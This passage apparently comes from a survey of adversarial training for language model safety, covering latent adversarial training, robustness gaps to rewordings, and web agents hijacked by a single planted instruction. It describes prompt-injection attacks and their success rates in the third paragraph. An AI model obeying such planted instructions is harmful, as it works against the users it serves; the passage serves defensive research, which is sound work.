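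In latent adversarial training, the attacker perturbs the activations of a middle layer, rather than the input, to push the model towards a harmful answer, and the developers train the model to refuse anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the usual reason for working with activations, which is that they represent high-level concepts more abstractly than the input does, so changes made there may last better. Researchers are also trying to reduce the method's drawbacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) searches for attacks on a copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports stronger resistance to attacks without loss of usefulness or excessive refusals.

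Protection depends on what the training covers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings. They attributed this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write, and got better results by generating more varied examples.

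Agents that act on the web are harder to protect. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), an agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without interference but only 23.0% when a strong language model could plant one instruction in what the agent read. Three rounds of adversarial training raised the completion rate under attack to 30.7%. Every version of the agent still had its completion rate fall by at least 47 percentage points against an attacker not used in training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for larger-scale adversarial training and new algorithms.

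Even if these methods become much more effective, there is less reason to expect them to produce human concepts than there was for images. A person can look at a slightly altered photograph and confirm that it still shows a dog. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no text, and a perturbed activation usually corresponds to no input that anyone has seen, so people can't judge whether the change should matter. Developers apply human judgement mainly when they choose which answer to train the model to give. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests under every such perturbation while representing harm in a way that no one would recognise.
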